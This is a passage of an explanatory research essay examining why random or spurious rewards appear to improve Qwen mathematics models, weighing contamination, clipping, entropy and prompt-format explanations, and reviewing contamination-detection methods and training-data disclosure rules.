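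Park and colleagues conclude that falling entropy is the consistent driver of training with random rewards across many model families, and that the gains on Qwen are a predictable result. Lower entropy makes output less varied, which can raise a score. For example, a model might get a problem right in 60% of its attempts and spread the other 40% over many different wrong answers. If training makes it give its most common answer nearly every time, it will be right nearly every time. But if its most common answer is wrong, the same change removes its occasional correct answers.

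Chen and colleagues disagree that lower entropy explains the improvement. Accuracy rose in some of their runs while entropy was rising, and in a run on harder training problems, entropy fell without a good result. They also show that random rewards without clipping can raise or lower entropy. In a choice between two options, the average update reduces entropy if the likelier option has a probability below about 0.82 and increases it above that. Entropy is therefore useful for describing how training changes a model, but it doesn't determine whether the model improves.

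### Where these accounts conflict with contamination

These explanations conflict much less than they appear to, because some concern what training amplifies and others concern why it amplifies anything. If a stored answer is already a likely continuation, clipping or lower entropy could make it more likely still. Clipping can therefore explain how random rewards bring out leaked answers just as well as it explains how they bring out code.

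Wu and colleagues hold that the amplified behavior is mostly recall, whereas Shao and colleagues emphasize a method of solving problems. If it is a method, it should still help on new questions, where recall can't. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that a model can gain without contamination.

Their main evidence is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs. With random rewards and no clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and performance collapsed. It also improved with clipping. On a harder training set of past AIME problems, this model and QwQ-32B improved steadily in the early epochs, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, even though it may be contaminated.

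These results show that the effect is not limited to Qwen's mathematics models, but they are weak evidence that it occurs without leaked questions. Chen and colleagues say that the Llama model's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH-500, and QwQ comes from Alibaba, like the Qwen models. The Llama model, which DeepSeek had trained on long reasoning, may also have improved simply by finishing more of its answers within the experiment's 8,192-token limit. Shao and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen model did improve with random rewards, but only after about 100 steps.

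To explain who benefits, Chen and colleagues propose a model of "reward misalignment". Suppose that n of the G answers in a group are correct. A perfect reward would give the correct answers a total of n(G − n)/G above the group average. They define the damage as the part of this total that random rewards fail to deliver, and find

average damage = n(G − n)/G, variance = n(G − n)/(4G)

With 16 answers, the average damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Once more than half of the answers are correct, both quantities fall as the model gets stronger, which fits the smoother training curves of strong models. But the average damage equals the entire signal a perfect reward would have given. Random rewards therefore give correct answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is, so the formula explains why strong models fluctuate less but not why they would improve.

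*Mirage or Method?* also points to existing strength, identifying the deciding factor as whether the pretrained model already does well on the target task. It measures this by the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. That share may well predict which models respond to spurious rewards. However, a model that has memorized part of a test will also solve more of it in k attempts, so the measure doesn't distinguish skill from recall.

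A less noticed result from Shao and colleagues is better evidence against contamination as the whole explanation. OLMo2-7B-SFT writes code in nearly all its answers, although its answers without code are more accurate. Its score fell when they rewarded only the answer format, or only wrong answers. When they gave the same rewards but withheld them from any answer that contained Python, the model gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively. Neither reward favored correct answers, and the starting score was only 21.4%. The gains are modest, but we would expect them if spurious rewards can help by moving a model from a less accurate way of answering to a more accurate one.

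### Starting scores that were too low

A gain depends on the starting score as much as on the final one. In a 2025 post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven well-known reinforcement learning papers, including the spurious-reward and one-example studies. For each paper, they compared the model's reported score before reinforcement learning with Alibaba's own figures or with those in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), a standardized re-evaluation of reasoning models that Prabhu co-wrote.

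Most of the papers reported starting scores well below these reference scores, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's standardized score on MATH-500 was 64.3%, while Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4%. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing could have produced much of the improvement without any training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that gains from reinforcement learning dropped on AIME 2025, while gains from supervised fine-tuning were more stable.

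Researchers at the chipmaker Graphcore made a rough correction based on this objection by subtracting about 15 points from each MATH-500 gain in an early draft by Shao and colleagues. That left gains of about 15 points from rewarding correct answers, 10 from rewarding wrong answers, 5 from random rewards and none from the format reward.

A reader of the post by Chandak and colleagues questioned this kind of comparison. The reader first thought 49% plausible, because Alibaba had reported only 55.4% for the base model with four worked examples. Chandak and colleagues replied that this figure was for the full MATH test set, and that two other papers had reported about 64% on MATH-500. The reader's stronger point was that a better evaluation might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, leaving the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting every model the same way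 would be ideal, but said that to their knowledge the trained models were not available. The reader concluded that the papers provided insufficient evidence, not that their claims were wrong.

Shao and colleagues report an experiment in an appendix that partly resolves this. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts before further training, then trained and tested it with each prompt.

| Prompt | MATH-500 before training (%) |
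|---|---|
| Qwen's default, with instructions before the question | 49.4 |
| The words "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 |
| The prompt from *A Sober Look* | 61.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's, with instructions after the question | 63.2 |
| Meaningless Latin filler | 68.8 |

Qwen's default prompt and SimpleRL-Zoo's contain the same instruction, to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The main difference is that the default puts it in the system message, before the user's question, while SimpleRL-Zoo puts it after the question. This small change is associated with a difference of 13.8 points. After training, the models using the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts all reached similar scores. The better prompt therefore helped the untrained model much more than the trained ones, which reduced the gain from training.

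We can divide a reported gain into two parts:

gain = (trained score − untrained score with a better prompt) + (untrained score with a better prompt − untrained score with the default prompt)

Training with random rewards raised the model's score by 21.4 points, to 70.8%. Switching the untrained model from the default prompt to SimpleRL-Zoo's raises its score by 13.8 points, so nearly two-thirds of the gain only made up for the default prompt, and 7.6 points remain. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, of which 15.3 remain after the same adjustment. If we use the Latin filler as the better prompt instead, random rewards contributed only 2 points. Wu and colleagues measured 72.2% for the untrained model with no chat template, which is higher than its score after random-reward training. Their evaluation differed in other ways, so the comparison is approximate.

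The template may lower the starting score because it differs from the format of Qwen's earlier training data. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, found some evidence for this. Asking for answers in a format other than the base model's native box caused difficulties in reinforcement learning, and prompts closer to the model's earlier training made its reasoning more stable. Rewarding format alone added 13.8 points in Shao and colleagues' experiments, the same amount as switching to SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt. The exact match is a coincidence, but both changes probably correct some of the same faults.

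Low starting scores can't fully explain Qwen's gains, because random rewards did not help the OLMo 2 base model, which started much lower. A model must also have something useful to draw on once the mismatch is gone, and the measurement objection doesn't establish whether that is skill or memory.

### A proposed circuit for recall

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by comparing the base model with a version trained on spurious rewards. Its first result concerns perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer of T tokens y₁ to y_T after a question x, it is

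perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The researchers tracked perplexity over 150 steps of training on wrong answers. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell for the correct answers but rose for the full text, including the questions, a result they call the perplexity paradox. Both kinds of perplexity rose in Llama and OLMo. On LiveMathBench, the newer test, Qwen's perplexity stayed high. This pattern is probably the strongest evidence in the paper. It fits recall better than improved reasoning, because the model predicts the answer straight after the question, with no working in between.

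To find the layers responsible, the team then copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and checked how many of the trained model's correct answers this restored. Copying from the feed-forward blocks, which many researchers regard as the main store of a model's facts, restored more than copying from the attention heads. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 of 28 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The team proposes that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a stored answer, and that later layers adapt the model's internal signals to it.

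To test this, they reset parts of the trained model to their original weights. The table shows percent accuracy on the questions they treat as leaked, which the model had begun to answer correctly during training.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78 | 50 |
| After spurious-reward training | 98 | 88 |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86 | 72 |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92 | 78 |

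Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500, so changes in those layers contribute to the gain. But they are not enough to produce it alone. When the team kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, accuracy on the Minerva questions was 46%, slightly below the base model's.

Two results in the table cast doubt on the recall interpretation. First, the base model answers 78% of the MATH-500 questions correctly, although the team selected those questions because the model had got them wrong. The team attributes this to contamination that existed before training, but it also means that the same model can fail a question in one evaluation and pass it in another, as the objection about starting scores suggests. Second, resetting layers 18 to 20 had a larger effect on Minerva Math than on MATH-500, even though Wu and colleagues found that this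 Qwen model could complete hardly any Minerva questions from their opening words. If those questions didn't leak, the layers must do something other than retrieve memorized answers.

Weakening ten selected neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. Results on the clean test followed no consistent pattern. These effects are small compared with the original gains.

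In a final experiment, a classifier read the activity in layer 19 to detect leaked questions, and the system weakened 50 neurons only if the classifier flagged the question. It flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had changed from wrong to right, and the model then lost 19 of its 128 correct answers. It flagged none of the questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, and only three from two other recent tests with 100 questions each.

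*Spurious Rewards Paradox* says in its conference summary that weakening the shortcut leaves performance on fresh questions mostly unchanged. In the audit, this result is almost automatic because the system does nothing to questions it hasn't flagged. The audit does show that the model handles many MATH-500 questions differently from new ones, and that about 15% of the newly correct answers depend on the selected neurons. Partial weakening may miss some recall, so the true share could be higher. The classifier may also respond to familiar wording rather than a stored answer.

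The researchers don't attribute every gain to recall. LiveMathBench scores rose slightly after spurious training, and performance improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest the model had learned to organize its solutions better. Evidence from other models is mixed. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model showed a similar dependence on layers 18 to 20, but Qwen3-8B did not when the team copied activations between the model's two versions.

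### Predictions and results

Tests on new questions and other model families separate these explanations better than MATH-500 scores do, but the available tests of both kinds are small or confounded. Prompt mismatch appears to explain more of the random-reward gain than any other single factor. Recall more directly explains why the gains on AIME 2025 are much smaller, and the OLMo result suggests that a change of habits also contributes.

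| Explanation | Expected on new questions | Expected in other families | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of leaked questions | No gain | Gains only in models that saw the questions | Little gain on AIME 2025 and at most marginal gains on Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems; base Llama and OLMo models rarely gained |
| Clipping strengthens common habits | Gains if the habit suits the problem | Gains where the common habit is a good one | Code use and accuracy rose together in Qwen's mathematics models; teams disagree on whether clipping is necessary |
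| Lower entropy | Gains if the most common answer is right | Gains under the same condition | Accuracy sometimes rose while entropy was rising |
| Existing strength on the task | Gains on problems the model can often solve | Gains in any strong model | R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B improved, but neither is a clean test |
| Poor prompt or answer format | Gains similar to those on old questions | Gains where the prompt suits the model badly | Other prompts raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 6 to 19 points; little gain on AIME 2025 |
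| Move away from a bad habit | Gains if the better habit suits the problem | Gains if the reward discourages the bad habit | OLMo2-7B-SFT gained 5.5 to 8.9 points on MATH-500 when rewards excluded code |

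## Auditing a corpus the developer has not disclosed

Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's training data for test items because the Allen Institute had published it. Nobody outside Alibaba can do that for Qwen, and most other developers also keep their corpora private. For these models, outsiders have to rely on the model's behavior and the developer's statements about its data. The table lists five behavioral tests.

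| Test | What the auditor needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated items | Test questions and the model's output | Share of questions the model finishes word for word |
| Item order | A benchmark in its published order, and token probabilities | Whether the published order is more likely than shuffled ones |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities, and ideally similar text the model hasn't seen | How familiar each item looks to the model |
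| Old and new tests | Two test sets of similar difficulty, one written after the model's training | Drop in accuracy on the newer set |
| Altered items | Test questions and edited copies | Drop in accuracy on the copies |

### Finishing a truncated question

The partial-prompt test that Wu and colleagues ran on the Qwen models is the easiest to interpret. An exact completion is strong evidence of exposure when the ending is long and hard to guess. If a model that had never seen a question could still pick each next word correctly half the time, it would get a 20-word ending right about once in a million attempts. Completing a short or formulaic ending is much weaker evidence, so the auditor should also test questions written after the model's release to see how often the model guesses correctly.

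Even a perfect match doesn't show when the model was trained on a question, because exposure during pretraining, mid-training or post-training would produce the same output. A failure to match may only mean that chat tuning has hidden the memorized text, as it did in Qwen3, and many commercial models are available only in chat form.

### Preferring the published order

A benchmark usually circulates as a file with its items in a fixed order, and a model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) turns this into a statistical test. The auditor runs the items through the model in their published order, adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, and repeats this for many shuffled orders. If the items could equally well come in any order, a clean model should have no preference for the published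 one. In its simplest form, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

so 999 shuffles can give a value as low as 0.001.

The main advantage of this test is a known false-alarm rate, which the other four lack. It could detect leaks in models as small as 1.4 billion parameters, even when the test set had only 1,000 items and appeared only a few times in the corpus. An audit of four public models with this method found little sign of widespread contamination.

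*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a multilingual evaluation, reached nearly the opposite result with the same test. At a threshold of 0.001, it flagged every open model it tested except the Gemma base model. Some of those leaks may be real, but the test's guarantee fails if a clean model would also assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. This could happen with XQuAD, one of the flagged datasets, because its published order groups questions about the same passage, and shuffling individual questions breaks up those groups. Shuffling whole passages would avoid this problem.

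The test also misses most of the leaks that matter for competition mathematics. It depends on the model having learned the order of the problems, which it can't do if each problem appeared in a separate forum thread or the developer shuffled the items before training. A 30-problem contest is also far smaller than the test sets on which the method has worked.

### Scoring familiarity from token probabilities

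Membership inference tries to decide whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version uses the model's average loss, on the assumption that a model predicts text better if it has trained on it. But plain, predictable prose also has a low loss. Min-K% therefore looks only at the k% of tokens that the model found least likely, a set S, and averages their log-probabilities:

Min-K% = (1/|S|) Σ log p(token | earlier text), summed over the tokens in S

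New text usually has a few surprising words, such as an odd number in a word problem, and those words are less surprising to a model that has seen them before. A successor, Min-K%++, first rescales each token's log-probability:

z = (log p(token | earlier text) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens. The rescaling corrects for positions where any continuation would be unlikely.

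The strongest attacks, such as LiRA, also use reference models. In the full version of LiRA, the auditor trains models with and without the text and checks which group's losses on it are closer to the suspect model's. That requires training data like the developer's and enough computing power to train comparable models.

Researchers usually report the results of membership inference attacks as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 50%. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several attacks on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public corpus, and found that in most settings they barely did better than guessing. They give two reasons for this. The models saw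 a huge amount of text, each piece only a few times, and the line between training text and other text is blurry because much of what people write overlaps.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) scaled a stronger attack, LiRA, to models of up to a billion parameters, with reference models trained on over 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack worked, but its AUROC stayed below 70% in practical settings.

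An AUROC of 70% is of limited use for identifying leaked items. If familiarity scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for leaked items and one for clean items, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the clean items catches only about 18% of the leaked ones at this AUROC. At that threshold, if a tenth of a benchmark leaked, around seven in ten of the flagged items would be clean.

An auditor who only wants to know whether a benchmark leaked doesn't need to classify each item. With the same two curves, the average scores of 250 leaked and 250 clean questions would differ by about eight standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. But clean questions are hard to find. If the whole benchmark was public, every item may have leaked, and newly written questions may look less familiar only because their wording or subject matter is different.

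### Reinforcement learning can hide the traces

Many current models go through reinforcement learning after any leak. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects ten detection methods in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions that included half the questions from each of six benchmarks, then ran GRPO on clean data. The detectors had to distinguish the leaked half from the other half. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned four finished reasoning models on leaked questions with reasoning traces, as the last training step. The table gives the average AUROC in percent for some of the detectors, with the range over the four models in the last column.

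| Detector | After the leak | After GRPO | Leak into finished reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word recall | 52.8 | 52.2 | 50.3–56.6 |
| Min-K%++ | 49.6 | 43.6 | 53.7–58.5 |
| Min-K% | 75.0 | 61.3 | 54.7–62.4 |
| Average loss | 75.5 | 61.3 | 55.2–62.6 |
| LiRA | 89.1 | 80.1 | 52.2–65.6 |

Some methods detected a fresh leak fairly well (first column), although the successor to Min-K% did no better than guessing. GRPO then weakened every method that had worked. In a longer run of 156 steps, the detectors that need no reference model fell almost to chance. LiRA held up best in the table, but the version used there assumes that the auditor has data resembling the training set.

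Most of the score inflation survived GRPO. Before GRPO, the contaminated model averaged 47.2% on the six benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for a model fine-tuned only on clean data. After GRPO, the contaminated model averaged 45.6%. Wang, Li and colleagues count this as 7.1 points of remaining inflation, but a clean model that went through the same GRPO scored 40.5%, so 5 points is the fairer figure. Kocyigit and Yildirim similarly found that post-training revived a leak's benefit after it had seemed to vanish.

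The cause appears to be clipping, the same rule that Shao and colleagues use to explain gains from random rewards. Most of the detectors depend on a gap in loss:

G = average loss on correct answers to unseen questions − average loss on correct answers to leaked questions

After GRPO without clipping, the loss-based detector stayed close to its starting point, at 73.3%, but with clipping it fell to 61.3%. The team thinks clipping reduces the influence of the most unusual correct answers, which are more common on unseen questions. Training then concentrates on typical answers, so the loss on unseen questions falls faster and G shrinks. The proof relies on a simplified setting, but training with and without clipping in a second algorithm gave the same pattern.

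In the second experiment, the leak raised the average score of one Llama-based model from 48.4% to 60.1% but was almost undetectable, because the model's confidence rose by about the same amount on leaked and unleaked questions. Similarly, in Spiesberger and colleagues' work, training on half of MuSR raised scores equally on both halves. A method that looks for a difference between seen and unseen questions cannot detect a leak that teaches a model how to handle the whole type of question.

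These results concern leaks during fine-tuning, and pretraining leaks may behave differently. The benchmarks are also small, with 15 AIME questions in each half. Still, an audit of a finished reasoning model will probably come back negative whether or not its developer trained it on the test.

### Why a negative result means little

Suppose a model can finish 20% of the questions it has trained on and 1% of those it hasn't. Finishing a question then multiplies the odds that the model trained on it by 20, while failing multiplies them by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81. An auditor who started at even odds would be 95% sure of exposure after a success and still 45% sure after a failure.

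Failures to recall many questions are cumulative evidence against a leak only if the auditor knows that the model would have remembered leaked questions, and often it would not. The forgetting studies found that a few copies early in training have little lasting effect. In the experiment above, a test for word-for-word recall scored 52.8% on a model that had just been trained on the questions. That model may not have been trained to produce the questions themselves, since fine-tuning often trains only on the responses. But the questions were certainly in its training data, and its scores were almost nine points too high.

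The problem is worse for paraphrases, instruction data and reasoning traces. An auditor can truncate a MATH question because its exact wording is public, but nobody outside the company knows the wording of a privately generated paraphrase or trace, so there is no text to truncate or check token probabilities on. For this reason, Wang, Li and colleagues had to score text that the model itself generated. Some behaviors, such as a base model answering best without a chat template or reasoning well after "Okay", suggest what kind of text the model was trained on, but ordinary forum threads could produce some of the same behaviors.

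If a recall test shows that a model has memorized particular benchmark questions, it can refute the claim that the model's answers to those questions reflect general ability. No recall test can establish where an ability came from, because a model that remembers no benchmark may still have trained on a hundred billion tokens of worked solutions.

### New questions and their sample sizes

An auditor can compare old and new tests without token probabilities. The auditor takes a benchmark that was public before the model's training and a similar one written afterwards, and measures how much accuracy drops. If the two are equally difficult, the drop estimates how much recall contributed to the old score. Tests are seldom matched that closely, so the auditor also needs a control model that probably didn't see the old test. The estimate is then the suspect model's drop minus the control model's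 drop.

Contest problems make convenient new tests, but there are very few of them. If a model answers a share p of n problems correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 30 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. The variance of the difference between two such scores is the sum of their variances, so its standard error is √2 × 9.1 = 12.9 points. To be significant at the usual 95% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 times its standard error, or about 25 points. The next table applies the same calculation to larger tests.

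| Problems in each test | Standard error of one score (points) | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 25.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 13.9 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

With 30 problems, a real drop of 25 points would pass this threshold only about half the time. The real drop would have to be about 36 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Most of the effects in dispute are smaller than that.

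The standard error is smaller when accuracy is far from 50%, but AIME comparisons remain weak. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% on AIME 2024 and 6.9% on AIME 2025. This gap is 11 points, but by the formula it would need to be about 16 to stand out from noise at those accuracy levels. Both scores average 16 answers per problem, which removes some of the sampling noise but not the noise from having only 30 problems, some of which happen to suit the model. The partial-prompt test separated the two years much more clearly.

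New tests are also useful only briefly, because the problems and their solutions go online within days. They also can't show whether mid-training included traces or instruction data, since such data should help about as much on new problems as on old ones.

### Altering the old questions

Changing the numbers or wording of existing questions gives the auditor as many new items as the benchmark has old ones. It also allows a more sensitive calculation, because each altered question has its own original. Only the pairs with different outcomes matter. If the model solves b questions only in the original form and c only in the altered form, then

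z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value beyond 1.96 is significant at the 95% level. With 500 pairs, b = 60 and c = 40 give z = 2.0. A drop of four points is then detectable, compared with 6.2 points for two separate tests of 500 problems.

Interpreting the drop is harder. New numbers can make the arithmetic more difficult, so a clean model may lose points too, and a control model is again useful. A stable score is also ambiguous, because a leak's benefit can persist after rewording, as it mostly did in *LeakScale*. If the answer changes along with the numbers, simple recall fails, but a model that has practiced many variants of the question will still do well.

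### What developers disclose

Model reports differ widely in how much they reveal about training data. The Olmo 3 report itemizes its datasets, while the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, lists "AI-generated synthetic data" as one of several broad categories. A reader can't tell from this whether Google used ten million tokens of synthetic data or a trillion, or at which stage of training.

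On average, disclosure seems to be getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 and found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque areas. Part of the fall reflects changes to the index, since the researchers tightened several indicators and scored some of the 13 companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

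California now requires developers to describe their training data, including the sources and owners of datasets and the number and types of data points (Johnston, *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*). The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were general (PYMNTS, *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*, 2026) and did not describe individual datasets.

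The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content on an official template. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

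In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, found four published summaries of training content and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not joined informal talks. The Commission didn't name the companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

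By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack one. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 a C and a D+. Small open developers such as Pleias get the top grades. In August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) named Alibaba among the Chinese companies whose summaries the lab couldn't find. DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries, but the tracker doesn't list any of Alibaba's Qwen models, even among those missing a summary.

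Alibaba released the Qwen models in the small-data experiments, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, before August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the EU market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and they may leave out information that is no longer available or would be too burdensome to retrieve.

### Would an EU summary reveal mid-training data?

In most cases, the public summary of training data required by the EU AI Act would not show which data a developer used in mid-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pretraining to alignment, including mid-training, but combines them all. Providers don't have to disclose the mix of sources, and they report the total amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top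 range includes both the small SmolLM3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*.

Providers must name a public dataset in the summary only if it is "large", meaning more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. For a model trained on about 6 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 180 billion tokens. Olmo 3's entire mid-training mix has 100 billion tokens and its reasoning traces 8.3 billion, so a summary could cover all of this data with a general description. The threshold would be lower for a developer that mostly uses its own web crawl, because only public datasets count towards the total.

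The section on synthetic data is more promising because providers must say whether they trained on another model's output and, if that model is on the market, name it. Outsiders could then learn that a model was trained on output from, say, DeepSeek-R1. They still wouldn't know whether the text consisted of reasoning traces, how much there was, or whether it was added before or after the base model was finished, which the origin claim depends on. The section also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich" data, and a developer might argue that this exclusion covers web pages rewritten as questions and answers.

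The template doesn't cover benchmark contamination. Its section on data processing covers copyright opt-outs and illegal content, but explicitly excludes data selection meant to improve a model's abilities. This reflects the law's purpose, which is mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, although the Commission also mentions scientific research.

Grades for these summaries therefore measure how well a provider filled in the form. Blankvoort and colleagues gave SmolLM3 60% for transparency and zero for usefulness on synthetic and other data, after its developer left out one field and put that field's information in the next one. Yet outsiders know far more about SmolLM3's training stages than about those of most models with better-formatted summaries.

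### Why developers keep their data private

The stated reason for not disclosing a corpus is competition. PYMNTS reports that companies regard details of their datasets as commercially sensitive, and the Commission designed the template to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". It is plausible that a detailed description of the data would be valuable to rivals, because model architectures are widely known and the mid-training experiments on Llama suggest that the choice of data can determine how much a model gains from reinforcement learning.

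Legal risk probably matters too, though companies have less reason to mention it. A developer that lists its sources makes it easier for potential claimants to find grounds for a lawsuit. The AI Accountability Lab notes that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries it had examined by August. Contracts and privacy law can also prevent a company from releasing licensed text or user conversations.

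A developer with these reasons for secrecy could still publish the results of its own overlap searches, including searches by meaning, without revealing the corpus. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest releasing more intermediate checkpoints, which would let outsiders test a model before reinforcement learning hides evidence of contamination. For small-data claims, the most useful checkpoint would be one from just before mid-training. Researchers could fine-tune that checkpoint and the final base model on the same few hundred examples, then compare the gains to see how much depends on the mid-training data.

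## Models whose training data are known

Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3, including the one from just before mid-training, along with the exact tokens they trained on at each stage, the larger pools they selected those tokens from, and the training code. Developers train vintage models only on text from before a chosen historical date, so if the dates are right, researchers can rule out later material without a list of the documents in the corpus. For example, a corpus that ends in 1930 can't include a Python tutorial.

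### What an open corpus permits

The simplest way to examine an open corpus is to search it. Developers do this, but outsiders can repeat the search with a broader definition of a match, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool that finds inexact matches in corpora of trillions of tokens. The paper lists 36 benchmark items that only the inexact search flagged and reports a manual check of each. One match is a passage on how direct current differs from alternating current.

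Outsiders can also remove one kind of data and retrain. To find out whether reasoning traces are behind a small-data gain, for example, they could proceed like this:

1. Take the checkpoint from just before mid-training.
2. Train one copy on the original mix and another on a mix without traces, with the same number of tokens of other text in their place.
3. Fine-tune both copies on the same few hundred examples.
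4. Compare the scores of both copies before and after fine-tuning.

If only the copy with traces gains from fine-tuning, the small set's effect depended on the traces. If both copies gain equally, the traces weren't necessary, although other data in the mix may have had the same effect. Studies should report all four scores, not just the two gains. Traces that raised a model's score by 20 points both before and after fine-tuning would leave the gain unchanged but still be the source of much of the final ability. The result also depends on what replaces the traces and whether the filter caught them all.

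Such experiments are affordable for mid-training but not for pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 45 days on the main pretraining run of their 32-billion-parameter model, which cost nearly $2 million at their assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. They completed two mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens in about a day and a half, for under $37,000 each.

### Reinforcement learning from the Olmo 3 base model

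Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 RL-Zero as an open alternative to RLVR experiments on models with undisclosed training data. They trained the RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning to the Olmo 3 base model without supervised fine-tuning first. For mathematics, they assembled 13,300 problems from four public collections. They removed overlaps with the pretraining and evaluation data, and any problem that the base model solved in all eight attempts.

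The base model did much better with a simple prompt than with the usual chat and thinking templates, because the mid-training mix left out most special formatting. The team therefore tried prompts on the base model first, and removed the test questions' instruction to box the answer.

Scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose steeply in the first couple hundred steps and slowly after that. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose, so training did more than make its usual answers more frequent. The team also compared two early base models with different mid-training data. During reinforcement learning, the one with too little reasoning data didn't produce longer responses or develop behaviors such as backtracking and checking. The problems and rewards alone were apparently not enough to produce those behaviors.

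As a control, the team repeated the training with rewards assigned at random. Scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark tested. They reasoned that if the corpus had overlapped much with the tests, random rewards would have brought out memorized solutions, as they seemed to do in Qwen. They took the result as evidence that they had removed the overlaps.

### Does the negative result show a clean corpus?

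Spiesberger and colleagues later found semantic duplicates of coding problems in Olmo 3's training data. Their finding shows that the RL-Zero team's conclusion holds only if "overlap" means close copies. It doesn't directly contradict the random-reward result, because the main RL-Zero tests in mathematics are the AIME contests, which their search did not cover.

Random rewards are also a poor way to detect semantic duplicates. They can make a model give a stored answer more often, but a problem with the same algorithm and different wording mostly teaches a method. A model could have learned from thousands of such problems and still gain nothing from random rewards. At most, the control supports the narrower conclusion that the Olmo 3 base model has no large store of easily recalled answers to these tests.

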